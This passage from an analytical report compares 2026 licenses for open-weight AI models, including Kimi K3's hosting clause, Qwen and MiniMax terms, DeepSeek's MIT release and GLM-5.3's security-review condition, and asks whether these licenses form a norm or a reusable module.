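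Whether OpenMDW reduces the number of licenses in use depends on what each adopter used before. Nvidia replaced several of its own license documents with a shared one. By contrast, Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* describes a startup moving models that were already openly licensed to a newer license that fewer lawyers have read, because it thought software licenses left ambiguity about the other parts of a release. The Linux Foundation's *NVIDIA lends support to OpenMDW licensing framework for AI models* acknowledges that most open-model developers still use MIT or Apache. Meta, which helped develop OpenMDW, released its Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0 in August.

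### A norm, or only for second-best models

These changes, like the earlier ones by DeepSeek and Ai2, replaced custom terms with permissive ones. They are evidence of a norm and not just a habit, because the companies dropped the restrictions in response to users' complaints. A developer who releases a mid-sized model with a list of bans can now expect people to ask why.

The change looks narrower because it covers only Gemma, which Google describes as a complement to its proprietary Gemini models. The largest version of Gemma 4 ranked third among open models on the Arena text leaderboard at launch, but Google sells better models. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed.

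Meta made the same division. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 five days after launching the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights. Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 too. Earlier in the year it had refused to release Muse Spark's weights, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

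If companies withhold the models that worry them most, the models they do release will tend to have few restrictions, and a count of licenses will make the companies look more relaxed than they are. Withholding the weights is a much stronger restriction than any license clause, but license surveys don't include it.

Nvidia fits this explanation badly, because it put OpenMDW on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. R1 was also among DeepSeek's strongest models when it came out under the MIT license. A better predictor is probably how much a company loses when others use its model freely. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, which people need whether or not they pay for a model, so it has less to lose than the Chinese developers that added conditions to their flagships in 2026. The evidence so far supports a norm of unrestricted release for models that a company doesn't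 need to sell, but there is much less support for such a norm for other models.

### Where the safety guidance went

A company that drops its bans may still address misuse outside the license. For example, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a very short usage policy that asks users to follow applicable law, which they already had to do. This avoids the mismatch that Chae and colleagues found with Alibaba's Qwen models.

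Most of the safety material is in the model card. OpenAI fine-tuned its larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI also warns in the card that attackers could remove the model's refusals after release and that companies may need to add their own safeguards.

OpenAI therefore did its own checking before the release, when it could still decide not to publish, and asked little of users afterwards. Testing before release protects against people who ignore licenses, which a license ban does not. It does less to prevent ordinary misuse, such as an insurer using a capable but not dangerous model to refuse claims. The insurer's lawyers can also ignore advice in a model card more easily than a ban.

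Guidance may last no longer than bans when people reuse a model. Neither Apache 2.0 nor OpenMDW requires a developer who fine-tunes a model to copy the safety advice from its card, and the new model's card tends to be much shorter than the original's. If the medical lab builds on gpt-oss and writes a new card about discharge notes, a hospital that reads only the lab's card may never see OpenAI's warning.

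## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: new conditions on the strongest open models

While Google and Nvidia dropped their custom terms in 2026, several Chinese developers added conditions to their strongest open-weight models. Most of these conditions are commercial-threshold clauses, which require large companies to ask permission, and few forbid harmful uses. In August 2026, Z.AI adapted such a clause for GLM-5.3 to require the largest hosting companies to pass a security review.

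### Thresholds before 2026

Meta made this kind of clause familiar with Llama 2 in July 2023. A company had to request a license, which Meta could refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users. The threshold applied to users in the month before the model's release, so a company that passed it later did not need to request one. Only a handful of companies were that large, and several of them were Meta's rivals.

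Chinese developers also set user thresholds, but at lower numbers. Alibaba's first Qwen model had a threshold of 100 million monthly users in 2023, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. An early MiniMax license had the same threshold, and its wording closely follows Llama 2's, including the ban on using the model's output to improve other language models.

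These terms then became less common for a while. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) credits DeepSeek's switch to the MIT license with leading many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup founded in 2023, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added condition, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces. Anyone who uses the model in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" in the product. Large companies didn't have to ask Moonshot for permission or pay it.

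### The Kimi K3 license

Moonshot opened access to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The company dropped the name "modified MIT" for the new license. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than open source.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page includes the full license, which grants MIT's broad permission but adds a condition for companies in the "Model as a Service" business. The license defines this as giving others access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition doesn't cover products that use a model only inside specific features, or services that only relay requests to models that others host.

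If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

The test depends on the size of the whole group, not on how much K3 earns. As Huxiu points out, a startup that makes $19 million a year, all of it from selling access to models, needs no agreement, but a giant cloud company needs one before it serves its first K3 customer. The clause also applies when the hosting business doesn't involve K3, so a cloud company that hosts only other developers' models still needs an agreement before it puts K3 into a photo app.

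Suppose the medical lab builds its summarizer on K3 and hospitals use it through a web page that only summarizes notes. The summarizer is probably a product with a model embedded in a feature, so the clause doesn't apply. If the lab also lets hospitals write their own prompts through an API, it is running a hosting business, but it earns far less than $20 million. Then a hospital chain with $500 million in revenue buys the lab. The chain is presumably now an affiliate, so the lab needs Moonshot's agreement, even though its product and number of customers haven't changed.

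The display rule from K2 remains, with the new name and the same thresholds. Its $20 million threshold applies to a product's monthly revenue, while the $20 million threshold in the hosting clause applies to the group's annual revenue, which makes it much easier to reach.

Neither rule applies to internal use, meaning use that doesn't make the model, its output or its abilities available to third parties. This exemption covers a cloud company that uses K3 to sort its own invoices, but not one that sends customers letters drafted by K3, because that output reaches third parties.

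Companies are also exempt from both rules if they use K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner". This gives a company with a very popular app a reason to buy access from a certified partner, since it then doesn't have to display the model's name.

K3's license does not list banned uses and only requires users to obey the law. It has no flow-down clause, only MIT's rule that every copy must include the notice, so a host could come across a K3 derivative that no longer includes the condition. This probably matters less to Moonshot than it would to a developer who wanted to stop harassment, because Moonshot only has to reach a limited number of hosting companies, and they know what K3 is.

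### Other Chinese flagships

The table lists the main condition in each license. "Group" means that the threshold counts the revenue of the company and its affiliates together.

| Model | Who has to act | Threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Any user | 700 million monthly users, group | Request a license |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Owner of a commercial product | 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
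| MiniMax M2.7 (April 2026) | Any commercial user | None | Get written authorization first |
| MiniMax M3 (June 2026) | Any commercial user | $20 million yearly revenue from the product | Get written authorization first; below the threshold, send one notice |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Model hosts | $20 million yearly revenue, group | Sign a separate agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Model hosts and makers of AI work assistants | $50 million yearly revenue, group | Get a separate license |
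| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August 2026) | Model hosts and makers of AI work assistants | None | Get a separate license |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August 2026 version) | Nobody | None | Keep the MIT notice |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Model hosts | $10 billion yearly revenue, group | Pass a security review |

MiniMax began with the strictest terms. Its license for M2.7, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB as the *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026), bars all commercial use without prior written authorization. Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, explained on Hugging Face that other companies had been hosting earlier models badly, compressing them too far or setting them up wrongly, and that users had blamed MiniMax. He also wrote that some people at the company had opposed releasing the weights at all.

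Users objected that trademark law would solve this problem better. MiniMax could let anyone host the model but forbid them to use its name unless they met its standards, much as Creative Commons controls the use of its own name. Others worried about personal use, and one asked what would happen if he used the model to fix a bug in Linux and companies then ran the fixed version commercially. The copy of the license that a user pasted into that discussion has four conditions. ScanCode LicenseDB's copy has a fifth, apparently added by MiniMax after the complaints, which permits free personal use, including coding.

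Two months later MiniMax released M3 on looser terms. Companies whose M3 products earn up to $20 million a year only have to send MiniMax one email and display "Built with MiniMax M3". Moonshot instead counts the revenue of the whole group toward its threshold.

MiniMax is also the only developer of the 2026 models in the table whose license lists banned uses. The M2.7 and M3 licenses have the same five bans, on illegal content, any military purpose, harm to minors, harmful disinformation, and discrimination or hate speech. The license for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea. According to Huxiu, MiniMax attributes the American exclusion to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios and the others mainly to changing regulation.

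Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop, under Apache 2.0 but wrote a custom license for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. The custom license covers hosting companies and makers of "AI work assistants", meaning products mainly for coding or office work. Alibaba sells two such products itself, Qoder and QwenWork.

Press accounts differ on which revenue counts toward the license's $50 million threshold. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as the revenue of services built on the model. eWeek describes it as a business's aggregate revenue, and Huxiu specifies that this includes affiliates. The aggregate reading is probably right, since it matches the clause in Moonshot's license. A large cloud company with a small hosting business would exceed the threshold only under this reading.

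Alibaba's next release, an experimental preview called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has a stricter license with no revenue threshold, so even a two-person startup needs Alibaba's permission to host the model commercially. Users promptly opened discussions on its Hugging Face page titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" and "Custom license?", the second followed by a sad face. Permissive licensing had become a norm, by the test of whether people ask for reasons when a model departs from it.

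DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under the MIT license and instead raised the price of its own service. The peak price of output went from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens on 13 August, the day the company published new weights. According to leaked notes cited by Huxiu, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued to investors that other companies couldn't run the model as cheaply as DeepSeek. A developer who believes this has little need for a clause against rival hosts, although the higher price makes it easier for those hosts to compete.

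### What the hosting clauses have brought in

The hosting clauses target the same kind of company as Elasticsearch's 2021 license change, a cloud provider that sells somebody else's free work. How much money the clauses can bring in depends on how many hosts pass the revenue threshold. According to an analysis on the blog Interconnected, Moonshot's $20 million threshold is "comically low", and nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Huxiu notes an exception in China, where SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. The clause therefore mostly affects big groups there, such as Alibaba and Baidu.

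Some companies have made deals. The Chinese software firm Chinasoft International disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement with Moonshot a week before the K3 weights came out. The head of the American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed an agreement to Reuters and said it includes technical help and early access to the next model. Reuters reported in late August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, but the talks were at an early stage. Huxiu concludes that the licenses have so far led to negotiations but not to significant revenue.

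A separate agreement with Moonshot binds the host whether or not copyright protects the weights, but the US government can block a contract with a Chinese company much more easily than it can stop the use of downloaded weights. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that US law clearly lets the government stop companies from using Chinese weights they have downloaded, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. But the Commerce Department can prohibit some technology transactions with companies from countries it treats as adversaries, and if the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts would have to end their agreements.

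### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It offered the model to subscribers at once but held back the weights for two weeks, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting security flaws than the company had planned. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that this ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the final stage of training. The card gives these scores, in percent:

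| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in source code) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (attacking hardened software) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.3 was the best model listed at finding flaws. It was far ahead of Kimi K3 at exploiting them, but well behind the closed models. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had already found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

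*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI tested the model during the delay with security partners it had vetted. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably speed up cyberattacks. The same article reports less alarming results for an earlier model, Kimi K3. In July, American and British government testers found that it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average.

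Z.AI published the weights at the end of August, on the 25th according to the Italian technology company noze (*GLM-5.3*) and on the 28th according to Cornelißen (2026, *GLM-5.3*). Cornelißen doubts that outsiders can judge what the delay achieved. On the model's Hugging Face page (*GLM-5.3*), one user complained that the model refused more requests than GLM-5.2 did, and another replied that this is no problem with open weights, presumably because further training can undo the refusals.

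A two-week gap is also not unusual. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after opening access to the model, and gave no safety reason for the wait. Holding back the weights makes the developer the only seller for a while, whatever its motive. The main evidence that Z.AI was worried is its explanation, which drew attention to a risk that a company interested only in sales would have had reason to play down.

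### The security review

GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT license, and SiliconANGLE reported at GLM-5.3's launch that its weights would come under an open-source license. The license Z.AI published with the weights follows MIT almost word for word, in English and Chinese, but adds one condition. A company must pass Z.AI's security review before using the model for any commercial purpose if it or an affiliate hosts models and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months.

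The $10 billion threshold applies to the group's total revenue. A company with $12 billion in revenue, of which $1 million comes from hosting models, needs the review, while a company with $9 billion in revenue, all from hosting, does not.

Z.AI carries out the review itself, and the review's scope and method "shall be reasonably determined by Z.AI". The clause sets no standard to meet and doesn't specify whether "security" means protecting the host's servers from intruders, screening customers, or watching for people who use the model to attack others. It gives no deadline for an answer and no right to appeal to anyone else. The license requires a pass before commercial use, but the clause doesn't provide for a second attempt after a failure. The word "reasonably" offers some protection, because a rejected company could argue in court that the review was unreasonable.

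Brand and Lambert also point out that the license doesn't define "affiliates", though the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law does define. A hosting startup in which a large cloud company owns a minority stake might or might not need the review, depending on which definition a court applied.

noze advises ordinary companies to treat the license as if it were MIT, since the threshold excludes them, but to record the condition in their compliance files. It also notes that a use subject to the developer's discretionary approval keeps the license outside OSI's definition of open source. Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under plain MIT, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the larger model.

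### Safety measure or bargaining tool

Reviewing hosts makes some sense as a safety measure. According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes uncompressed and 217 even in its most compressed version, so most people will use it through a host, which can watch for attacks and close accounts. The clause also doesn't depend on restrictions surviving when people fine-tune and re-upload the model. Z.AI's risk framework with Concordia AI points out that restrictions can be lost this way.

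The threshold is the weakest part of this case. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba are well above $10 billion and have large security departments. A criminal would more likely pick a small host that does little vetting, and small hosts need no review. Anyone with the hardware can also run the model privately, and other developers attached no such condition to models with similar abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released under MIT the day before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, scored 83.3% on CyberGym, slightly less than GLM-5.3.

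The wording suggests that the clause is a bargaining tool. Apart from the sum and the duty it imposes, it matches almost exactly the clause in the Kimi K3 license, which Moonshot uses to get a share of hosts' revenue. Z.AI also competes with the largest clouds, because it sells access to its own models. That business provided 26% of its revenue in 2025 and nearly tripled that year. Since Z.AI sets the scope of the review, it could use the review to delay those competitors or to start a negotiation.

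But a company that mainly wanted money would probably have set a lower threshold. Z.AI's is 500 times Moonshot's, so every medium-sized host can sell GLM-5.3 without paying, and the clause doesn't mention payment.

A third motive may have been reputation. The license came out less than two weeks after Brockman's warning, during a public argument over whether such models should be released, and a review that affects a few giant companies is an easy way to show concern. The motives are compatible, and the license's text doesn't show which mattered most. Published criteria or an outside reviewer would be evidence for the safety motive. So would a threshold based on how many people use a host or how well it screens them, since revenue is a poor measure of either.

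The review may also work badly for political reasons. An American cloud company would have to show a Chinese developer some of its security practices while US officials are debating limits on Chinese models. If the company declined, it could not offer GLM-5.3 commercially, and its customers could turn to smaller hosts that nobody has reviewed.

### Whether the clauses form a module

The wording has spread quickly. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI use the same definition of a hosting business, including the phrase about "meaningful control", and all three exclude companies that merely relay requests. Alibaba's display rule has the same thresholds as Moonshot's. Some details still differ:

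| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GLM-5.3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of hosting | "Meaningful control" | "Meaningful control" | "Meaningful control" | None; any commercial use counts |
| Products with the model inside a feature | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included |
| Revenue that counts | Group | None | Group | Product |
| Must display the model's name | Above a threshold | Above a threshold | No | In any commercial use |
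| Exempts internal use | Yes | Yes | Not in the hosting clause | No |

Whether this counts as convergence depends on how finely one sorts the clauses. The five Chinese flagships of mid-2026, one each from Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and DeepSeek, have five different licenses, so the effective number of texts is 5. All but DeepSeek's require hosting companies above a certain size to get the developer's approval. If the licenses are grouped by whether they require approval, the effective number is about 1.5. If clauses with different thresholds or duties count as different, it is 5 again.

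The shared definition saves a host's lawyer some work, since she can read it once and then check each license for the revenue threshold, the duty and the exceptions. But Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI all leave "affiliates" undefined. This seems to fit Kahan and Klausner's point that a poor clause can become standard from the start, because the developers who copied the clause also copied the omission.

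A real module would need a steward to define that term and leave blanks for the threshold and the duty. None of these companies has much reason to take on the job, because each wants hosts to negotiate with it and sets what they pay in private agreements. Their terms also change too fast for a standard to form. Alibaba, for example, went from a $50 million threshold to no threshold within weeks.

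The license for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next comes closest to a reusable text. Alibaba gave it a version number and a general name, Qwen Community License 1.0, and its display rule refers to the "respective model name", so the company can use the same document for later models. Another developer would have to rewrite parts of it, because hosts must get their license from Qwen and the definition of a work assistant uses Alibaba's products as examples.
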